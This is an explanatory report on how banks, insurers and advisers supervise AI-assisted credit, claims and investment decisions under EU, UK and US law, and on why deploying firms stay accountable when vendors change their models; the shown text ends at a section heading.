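# Human supervision of AI-assisted credit, insurance and financial advice decisions, and who is accountable when a vendor changes the model

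## The decisions, the firms and the models involved

Banks, insurers and investment advisers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, whether to pay a claim and which investments to recommend. Some of their employees approve each decision, while others monitor a system that decides by itself. Much of the AI comes from outside companies that keep changing it after the sale, so the employee who reviews a decision often works for a different company from the engineers who can change the model.

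The deploying firm is the lender, insurer or adviser that uses an AI system in decisions about its own customers. The vendor is the outside company that supplies the system or score. The model developer is the company that built the underlying model, and it may be the vendor or the vendor's supplier.

### Scoring models, language models and agents

AI has no agreed definition, and some decades-old regression techniques could arguably count, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the US financial sector by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). For the person supervising a system, the useful distinction is the kind of output it produces.

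A predictive scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about a customer and produces a number, such as the probability that a borrower will miss payments. Its developer fits it to past cases whose outcome is known. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, found that gradient boosting was the most common model type, making up 32% of reported uses. Gradient boosting adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.

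A developer trains a language model on a very large body of writing so that it can generate text, such as a file summary, an answer to a question or a draft letter. The wording may vary between runs, and the text may contain errors that read as fluently as the rest.

An AI agent takes actions, working through a series of steps towards a goal that someone has set. It is usually a language model with access to other software, such as a customer database or a payment system.

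### A personal loan

Suppose a woman applies for a $10,000 loan on a bank's website. She enters her income, her job and the purpose of the loan, and the bank's software fetches her credit report. It may also fetch her bank transactions, or records of rent and utility payments, which GAO lists among the data that lenders use for applicants without a credit score. Some models then check her identity and her payslip. If they flag a problem, an employee may ask her for another document.

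The scoring model next produces a single number, say a 7% chance of default, and the bank applies its own rules to that number to decide what happens. It might approve everyone below 6%, refuse everyone above 12%, and send the applicants in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges credit risk. A firm's referral band is the range of scores or case types it sends to a person. At 7% the woman falls inside the band, so the underwriter opens her file, perhaps telephones her, and approves or refuses. At 5% she would have been approved in minutes without anyone opening her file.

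People also act before and after the individual decision. A credit committee chooses the two cut-offs, and a complaints team may reopen a refusal. US law requires the lender to give a refused applicant the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

Some platforms already process most loans without anyone opening the file. Upstart, a US company whose credit models more than 100 banks and credit unions use, reports that it fully automates more than 90% of loans, with no human intervention on its side. The lenders have their own staff, however, and according to the rating agency KBRA, a lender can use Upstart's application pages, credit model and verification process while still making loans under its own underwriting standards. For most of these loans, people at the lender probably exercise their judgement when they set those standards, well before any particular borrower applies.

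### An insurance claim

Pricing a life policy is much like scoring a loan. A model estimates mortality from the applicant's age, smoking history and medical answers, rules convert the estimate into a premium, and an underwriter handles the cases that do not fit. Claims are messier because much of the evidence is text and pictures.

Suppose a pipe bursts in a policyholder's kitchen. He fills in a form, uploads photographs and attaches the plumber's invoice. If the insurer uses AI throughout, an image model could estimate the cost of repair and a scoring model could rate the likelihood of fraud. A language model could condense the documents into half a page and later draft the letter that tells him the result. The insurer may pay small claims with low fraud scores at once and send the rest to a claims handler.

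The half-page summary can matter as much as the scores. Household policies commonly cover a sudden leak and exclude a slow one. If the plumber noted that the joint had been corroding for months and the summary omits this, a handler who works from the summary will pay a claim that the policy excludes. A summary that overstates the corrosion would lead the handler to reject a valid claim. In both cases the AI determines the outcome without recommending anything. The handler can check the original documents if the day's workload leaves time.

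In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 18 of the 19 insurers (95%) already used AI, the highest share of any sector. General insurance, which includes home and motor cover, was also among the areas where firms most often rated an AI use as highly material.

### A recommendation to invest

A saver with $20,000 asks a firm where to invest it. She answers questions about her age, her goals, how soon she will need the money and how large a loss she could bear. A scoring model, or sometimes a lookup table, places her in a risk category, which corresponds to a portfolio of perhaps 60% shares and 40% bonds.

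How a recommendation reaches the client depends on the firm. In a traditional practice, a language model might summarise the client meeting and draft the recommendation, which a human adviser edits and signs before the client sees it. A robo-adviser, a service that automates investment management, sends the recommendation directly to the client. Once the client accepts, it buys the funds and adjusts the holdings as markets move. GAO notes that such services may charge lower fees and accept smaller accounts than traditional advisers. It also describes chatbots that accept and process trade orders within certain thresholds.

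Many people follow public chatbots, which leaves them with no deploying firm to complain to. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), 80% of 18- to 40-year-olds with little investing experience have used AI for help with their investments, yet only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose tool's advice. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools giving general information rather than individual recommendations are currently outside regulation.

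### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The adviser who signs the recommendation and the underwriter who decides on the 7% applicant are both in the loop. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system decides, and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Staff who track approval and default rates on automatic loans are on the loop.

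One product can combine the two. The bank in the loan example keeps a person in the loop inside its referral band and on the loop outside it. The Bank of England's 2024 survey called such designs "semi-autonomous", meaning that a system makes a range of decisions alone but involves people in the critical or ambiguous ones. "In the loop" and "on the loop" don't describe the quality of the supervision. An underwriter who clicks through forty files an hour is as much in the loop as one who reads each file to the end.

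The distinction is harder to apply to agents. An agent that handles the kitchen claim might look up the policy, write to the plumber, compare repair quotes and order a payment. A handler who must approve every step loses most of the time the agent saves, while one who approves only the payment has to take the earlier steps on trust. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records similar concerns from bankers and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that agents challenge the very idea of a human-in-the-loop, and several wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits around the system as a whole.

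### From model developer to customer

In the simplest supply chain, one company is both model developer and vendor. Upstart, for example, builds its own credit model. A credit union that lends through Upstart's platform is the deploying firm, and the borrower is the customer. Using a language model usually adds another company to the chain. An AI company trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds a claims product on top of it, and an insurer buys the product. The insurer may have no contract with the AI company.

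The FCA's October 2026 guidance on good and poor practice covers AI tools developed in-house, supplied by third parties, embedded in other systems or used by staff to support their decisions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Embedded tools are the easiest to miss, because a routine update may add an AI summary feature to a document system that a firm bought years ago.

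Each company in the chain holds different information and different controls. The usual division looks like this, though contracts can shift it:

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results | The model, and how long each version stays available |
| Vendor | The instructions and settings around the model, and the data that its clients send | Those instructions and settings, and which developer's model the product uses |
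| Deploying firm | Its customers' files, the AI's outputs, and what later happened to each customer | Cut-offs, the referral band, who reviews what, and whether to keep the product |
| Customer | The outcome, and any reasons the firm gives | Errors in their own data, and sometimes the outcome, by challenging it |

The firm that deploys a model is best placed to notice that the model has started treating customers differently, but it is often the least able to find out why. Members of the AI Consortium, a forum of industry and public-sector experts that the Bank of England convenes, discussed this in February 2026. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record their concern that firms have limited visibility over model design, performance changes and update schedules, and limited control over the changes that vendors make, often at short notice. The members spoke for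 themselves, not for the Bank or their employers, and the minutes give no figures for how often this happens.

A model change is any change by a vendor or developer that can alter the output for the same customer, whether or not the product's name changes. Some vendors make such changes routinely. Upstart told shareholders in its 2025 annual report that it updates its model throughout the year and only periodically highlights a major release, such as Model 25 at the end of 2025. A lender that tracked only the named releases would miss the updates between them.

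### What UK firms report

The best recent figures come from the fourth edition of the Bank of England's UK survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published with the FCA on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between editions. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), and most of the detailed results are based on their answers. The wider sector may differ from the firms that took part.

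Third parties supply 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among systems that firms rate as highly material, meaning those with the greatest impact on the business, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53% in two years. These percentages count systems, and the ten largest respondents account for 62% of the highly material ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Buying decisions at a few large institutions could therefore have changed the third-party share among them substantially.

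Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about the ones they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for in-house systems, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Legal 500 notes that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems. Vendor assurance is the supplier's own account of how it built and tested the product. It describes the version the supplier tested, so it goes out of date when the model changes. Checks after launch might catch the change, but only about half of the full-survey firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews, although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy.

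Firms have adopted agents quickly but given them limited authority. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% have deployed agents that support human decisions, 46% have agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% have agents that act alone except where an action needs human approval. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or expect to within the coming year.

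A scoring model with two cut-offs can refuse a loan without involving an agent, so that 2% does not measure how rarely machines decide alone. When the Bank of England asked about automation in general in 2024, firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses.

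## Which decisions need a person, and what that person must be able to do

Whether any of those automated decisions needs a person depends on the product, the customer's country and how far the AI's output determines the outcome. For each decision, a firm can ask whether the law treats it as automated, whether it significantly affects the customer, which rule covers that product in that country, and what the person must be able to do. Job titles don't answer these questions. A European court could still call a decision automated even if an underwriter signed it, and a loan approved in minutes without human supervision may be lawful.

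The tests for automation and significance come from data protection law and matter most in the EU and the UK. Several US states regulate health insurance denials without using these tests, and investment advice rules nearly everywhere don't use them either.

### Is the decision automated in law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if the customer never objects.

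Despite the prohibition, a firm may automate a decision when that is necessary for a contract with the customer, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the customer has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer give their view, contest the outcome and have a person intervene. A national law that authorises automated decisions has to include those same rights. Article 22 therefore allows a good deal of lending with no person involved in the initial decision, provided that a person is available afterwards to anyone who asks.

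Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a lender can't avoid it by adding a token human step. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result, with no actual influence on it, doesn't count. The guidelines aren't binding law, but the CJEU has drawn on them.

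### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores consumers and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and explained broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its clients made the actual decisions. The dispute led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21).

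Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. To assess its effect, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Because the score played a determining role in those refusals, producing it was already a decision under Article 22, even though SCHUFA was not the lender.

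The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. A firm that buys a score today is in the bank's position, dealing with the customer without knowing how the score was calculated.

The Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score before the score counts as the decision. It relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, observed. If a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants who score below its usual limit, it is close to the facts of the case. If it lends to 300 of them after looking at their income and savings, it is probably using the score as one piece of evidence. Anything in between is a matter of judgement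 until there is another ruling.

The ruling doesn't make every vendor a decision-maker. SCHUFA was a "controller", the GDPR's term for a company that decides why and how to process personal data. A software vendor that runs a lender's data through a model on the lender's instructions is usually only a "processor", and the automated decision is then the lender's.

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The amended contract exception would allow automation to count as "necessary" for a loan contract even if an underwriter could have made the same decision. The 2018 guidelines suggest that automation is not necessary where a less intrusive method would work as well. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's text turns a prohibition into a permission with conditions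 and gives firms much more discretion.

A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), went back to describing Article 22 as a right but kept the point about necessity, so a firm could automate a decision even if a human could take it. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a 24 November bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, negotiations can begin only once the Parliament has adopted its own position. For now, the existing Article 22 applies.

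### Is the effect significant?

Credit is the easy case because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The sum can be small. In the CJEU's later case on credit assessments, discussed below, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, and the Court answered on the basis that Article 22 applied.

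Insurance decisions vary more. Rejecting a claim has a legal effect, since the insurer is refusing something the policyholder says the contract entitles them to. Refusing life cover, or quoting a premium the applicant can't afford, probably passes the test as well, but changing a motor premium by a few euros probably doesn't. A suggested investment portfolio has no legal effect by itself because the client still has to accept it. A robo-adviser that trades without asking the client again is harder to classify.

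Intermediate outputs are the hardest to classify. If handlers nearly always follow what the half-page summary in the kitchen claim implies, the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment could apply to that summary, even though a handler formally makes the decision. The judgment concerned a probability value, and its extension to text is untested. A cautious insurer would classify the claim by how its handlers use the summary rather than by its process diagram.

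### Credit in the EU: a right that covers assisted decisions too

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the European Union's second Consumer Credit Directive, gives consumers a right to human intervention wherever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of their data, not only when the decision is based solely on it. The woman with the 7% default score has this right because a model scored her, even if an underwriter then properly considered her file. Article 22 of the GDPR would have given her no claim in that case.

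Article 18(8) spells out what she can demand from the lender:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- the chance to express her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The lender must tell the applicant about her right to human assessment. If it refuses her credit, it must tell her without delay and, where applicable, disclose that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the decision.

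The right applies on request, so a lender could score 100,000 applicants automatically and need reviewers only for those who ask. The reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy, since the directive allows credit only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. Once the contract is signed, the lender can't use an incorrect assessment as grounds to cancel it or worsen the consumer's terms, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. This applies even if a model update caused the error.

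The directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers consumer credit up to €100,000 with no minimum, including many deferred-payment products, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), which describes the Irish regulations that took effect that day. But a directive binds lenders through national law, and not every country had its law ready. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) dates Germany's implementing law to 12 May 2026. The Dutch lower house approved its bill on 6 October, but the legislation was still in its final stages on 30 October, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). Until a national law is in force, a refused borrower has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

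### What counts as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) (C-203/22), the CJEU set out how much firms must explain under the GDPR when a decision is automated. A mobile phone operator had relied on a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet and turned down a customer, CK, for lack of creditworthiness. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the score it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy.

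An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to hand over the data, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The CJEU instead held that a customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender might say, for example, that she would have passed the credit check if her monthly debt payments had been €300 lower.

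A firm may claim that it can't explain a decision because the information is protected, for example as a vendor's trade secret. It must then give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the need to protect it against the person's right to an explanation. The Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

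"Actually applied" is a demanding standard for a firm whose vendor updates its model. If the previous version scored a customer in March, an explanation of the current version is wrong for that customer. The firm needs to know which version handled each file and have an explanation of that version.

### The EU AI Act: oversight duties from December 2027

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. These entries don't cover home or motor insurance, claims handling or investment advice. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people, which credit scoring does by its nature.

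Four articles matter most to the person in the loop:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14 | The system's design must let people oversee it: understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking), interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system |
| 26 | The deploying firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and tell customers that it uses one in decisions about them |
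| 27 | Before first use, lenders and life and health insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who could suffer harm, how oversight will work and what happens if it fails |
| 86 | A person whom a decision affects badly can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 is largely a design duty on the company that supplies the system. Article 26 falls on the lender or insurer, which can't meet it by buying a system with a good override function if its staff aren't allowed to use it. The firm must also update its Article 27 assessment if any element of the assessment changes, and a model change could easily alter who is at risk.

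These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so someone could argue that the right to an explanation already applies. The counter-argument is that the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are themselves in Chapter III. Lenders have little to gain from the dispute, since the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already entitle most refused borrowers to an explanation.

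The Act also has a grace period for systems on the market before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified this grace period. Broadly, those systems come under the high-risk duties only when their design changes significantly. A lender might buy a scoring product in 2026, rely on the grace period, and then find that the vendor's redesign in 2028 has ended it.

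### The UK: automated decisions allowed, with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever assesses that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

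The larger change is that a UK lender may generally automate a refusal, whereas an EU lender has to fit it into an exception. The UK lender must tell the customer about the decision, let them make representations, give them access to a person and allow them to contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

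Stricter conditions still apply to special category data, which includes health information, so a life insurer that prices on medical answers has much less freedom than a lender that prices on income. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change isn't retroactive, so decisions taken before 5 February 2026 stay under the old rules.

What counts as "meaningful" involvement is a matter for guidance, which was unsettled for most of 2026. The ICO published a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from May, cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment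 into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU's legal order.

### The US: a patchwork of state laws, mostly on health claims

No federal law gives a refused borrower a general right to have a person reconsider the application. The lender must send the borrower an adverse action notice stating its main reasons. A borrower who finds a mistake in a credit report can dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the credit bureau must investigate. A correction might help a new application succeed, but it doesn't require the lender to reconsider the old one.

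In health insurance, by contrast, legislators have singled out denials. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Since September 2025, Texas has barred firms that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has sought to prevent rubber-stamping by requiring a medical director to personally review the denial, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

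Federal rules add protection for some groups. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older people, a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. Employer health plans must decide appeals without deferring to the original denial, and the person who made that denial can't hear the appeal.

These laws concern medical care, so they would not help the policyholder with the burst pipe. Insurers handling home and motor claims must follow each state's general rules on fair claims practice. About half the states have also adopted a bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. It says that insurers' decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, but it is guidance and creates no right to a human reviewer.

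Colorado comes closest to a general rule. In 2024 it passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, but before that law took effect the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions, including those in lending and insurance, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the new law's main subjects as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

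DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the legislature dropped a good deal in the process, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, so no Colorado borrower could use it in early December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

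California's privacy regulations, with compliance due by the same date, also restrict automated lending decisions. They have limited practical reach because the state's privacy statute exempts much of the data that banks already handle under federal financial privacy law. However, their definition of human involvement is unusually precise and useful well beyond California.

### Investment advice: the duty follows the recommendation

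Financial advice must suit the client, whether a person or a model produced it. In the EU, the investment services directive MiFID II requires a firm to find out about a client's knowledge, finances and goals, including the ability to bear losses, before recommending anything. A regulation made under the directive expressly provides that using an electronic system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for the suitability assessment. The UK kept that rule. Firms can therefore lawfully offer robo-advice without a human adviser, but they can't defend an unsuitable portfolio on the grounds that software chose it.

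In the US, brokers who make recommendations to retail customers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to use reasonable diligence and have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. Investment advisers, including most robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty to give advice in their best interest throughout the relationship.

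The duty to supervise requires a named person. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires a firm to have a supervisory system, with procedures for a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) to review its transactions. FINRA told its members in 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI, including tools from outside vendors. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said the same year that a firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Both statements explain existing duties without creating new ones.

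Suppose the saver with $20,000 says she will need the money for a house deposit in two years. The tool still drafts a recommendation of 60% shares because her other answers suggested a high tolerance for risk. Neither EU nor US rules require an adviser to retype the draft, but an adviser who signs it without noticing the two-year deadline has recommended something unsuitable.

### What must the person be able to do?

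The laws require much the same abilities in different words. Meaningful human review means review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different decision from the AI. California's regulations are the clearest: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The AI Act adds training, support and awareness of automation bias.

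A weakness of these texts is that none sets a minimum review time per file, so it has to be inferred. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to consider all the relevant data in a loan file and a manager allows ninety seconds, the reviewer has formal authority but no real chance to use it.

To keep a decision from counting as automated, a person must be able to influence it before it takes effect, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains for UK employers. A review under the Consumer Credit Directive happens after the lender has assessed the applicant and usually after it has refused her. The reviewer must also be able to hear what she has to say and reopen a finished decision. One employee can do both jobs, but a lender that has staffed only its complaints desk has no one who can influence decisions before they take effect.

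### Three cases

If an underwriter reviews 400 files in the referral band in a month and follows the model every time, a regulator has good reason to ask what the underwriter actually does. Agreement doesn't break any rule, and a careful reviewer may often agree with a good model, but the band exists to collect doubtful cases. An underwriter who would independently disagree on one file in a hundred has only about a 2% chance (0.99 to the power of 400) of agreeing 400 times in a row. The run doesn't prove that the underwriter is deferring to the model, since easy files could explain it.

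If the underwriter contributes little, the decision counts as solely automated in the EU, and the lender needs an Article 22 exception. In the UK, the lender must provide the safeguards required for such decisions. Either lender might still be acting lawfully if it has told refused applicants about the automation and offers them a real reviewer. A lender gets into trouble if it added the underwriter so that it could skip those steps. US federal law has no equivalent test for credit.

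**A bought score with a fixed cut-off.** A lender buys a score from a credit agency and automatically refuses everyone below 600. This is the simplest version of the SCHUFA case. In the EU, the agency's score and the lender's refusal are separate decisions, and each company needs its own legal basis. The agency usually has no contract with the borrower, so it has to rely on consent or national law. The German court doubted that Germany's provision was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

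The lender can keep the cut-off in the UK if it provides the safeguards, and in the US if it gives the required notice. If the agency then changes its model, different people may fall below the cut-off even though it is still 600. The lender owes each of them an explanation based on the version of the model that scored them.

A language model summarizes the kitchen claim, concludes that the leak was gradual and drafts a rejection. A handler with twenty years' experience and full authority to pay reads the draft and signs it without opening the plumber's invoice. The handler has the competence and authority to decide the claim, but not the information. Under the 2018 EU guidelines, this review looks like a token gesture, and the policyholder could reasonably treat the rejection as automated. The AI Act's oversight duties wouldn't apply even after December 2027, since home insurance claims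 aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Some US states have stricter rules if the rejection concerns a knee operation instead of a kitchen. In California, a licensed professional must actually make the insurer's decision, and in Arizona, a medical director must exercise independent judgement. Colorado's new law covers decisions that the technology materially influences, so a person's signature wouldn't take the rejection outside its scope.

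### The rules by decision and jurisdiction

| Decision | Where | Binding law | Guidance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan | EU | GDPR Article 22; Consumer Credit Directive Article 18; AI Act | Data protection authorities' guidelines, 2018 | Article 22 in force, amendment proposed. Directive applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws. AI Act high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
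| Consumer loan | UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | ICO draft, March 2026 | Law in force since 5 February 2026. Final guidance expected later in 2026 |
| Consumer loan | US | No general federal right to human review; Colorado SB 26-189 | None creating such a right | Colorado law due to apply from 1 January 2027, subject to litigation |
| Life and health insurance pricing | EU | GDPR Article 22, with extra limits on health data; AI Act | 2018 guidelines | GDPR in force. AI Act high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
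| Life and health insurance pricing | UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D, stricter for health data | ICO draft | Law in force |
| Insurance claim | EU | GDPR Article 22 | 2018 guidelines | In force. Claims handling not on the AI Act's high-risk list |
| Insurance claim | UK | UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | ICO draft | Law in force |
| Health insurance denial | US | State laws including those of California, Texas and Arizona; federal rules for Medicare Advantage and employer plans | State regulators' AI bulletin | In force |
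| Home or motor claim | US | State claims-practice laws; Colorado SB 26-189 | State regulators' AI bulletin | Claims laws in force. Colorado law due from 1 January 2027 |
| Investment advice | EU | MiFID II suitability rules | ESMA statement, 2024 | In force |
| Investment advice | UK | Financial Conduct Authority suitability rules | The regulator's AI good and poor practice, October 2026 | In force |
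| Investment advice | US | Regulation Best Interest; advisers' fiduciary duty; FINRA Rule 3110 | FINRA notice on generative AI, 2024 | In force |

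## Why the firm that serves the customer stays accountable

None of the laws in that table makes an exception for a decision that went wrong because a supplier changed its software. A firm remains responsible for work it outsources, so a lender that pays another company to score its applicants, or an insurer that pays one to sort its claims, answers for the result as if its own staff had produced it.

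A vendor might update its scoring model on a Sunday night, causing a credit union to refuse forty applicants on Monday whom it would have approved on Friday. If those refusals break a rule, the credit union is responsible, even though its staff changed nothing and may not have known about the update. The vendor may owe the credit union money and may have to answer to its own regulator, but the credit union's duties to the applicants stay the same.

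### Where the rule comes from

EU law has the plainest wording on accountability. Under Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers, insurers "remain fully responsible" for their obligations when they outsource. The rules under MiFID II use the same words for investment firms, and add that senior managers may not delegate their own responsibility and that the firm's obligations to its clients do not change. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, repeats the phrase for technology contracts across banking, insurance and investment. This matters because a firm that subscribes to software may not think of itself as outsourcing.

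EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, applied the rule to AI in an opinion of August 2025. The opinion covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor lists as high-risk, so it applies to the kitchen claim, which the Act's oversight duties don't cover. An insurer is responsible for a system whether its own staff or a vendor built it. If the vendor won't disclose enough about the system, EIOPA expects the insurer to compensate with other safeguards, such as audits. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and doesn't bind insurers directly, but Solvency II does.

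The UK kept the EU wording in the FCA's outsourcing rules. The law firm Herrington Carmichael refers firms that rely on outside AI to two chapters of the FCA's rulebook, SYSC 8 on outsourcing and SYSC 15A on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its important services running).

US regulators have mostly stated this principle in guidance. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told banks that using third parties doesn't reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law. The guidance covers planning, due diligence, contracts, monitoring and ending the relationship with a supplier. The agencies can revise it themselves, but changing the underlying statutes takes an act of Congress. Those statutes bind the bank even when a supplier does the work,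 and the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises.

US state insurance regulators' AI bulletin asks insurers for a written programme covering AI systems, including those from vendors, with senior managers who answer to the board for it. New York's insurance regulator had already told life insurers in 2019 that they may not rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product doesn't discriminate. FINRA reminded brokers in 2021 that they keep ultimate responsibility for compliance when they outsource an activity.

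### Why "the vendor's model said so" is not a reason

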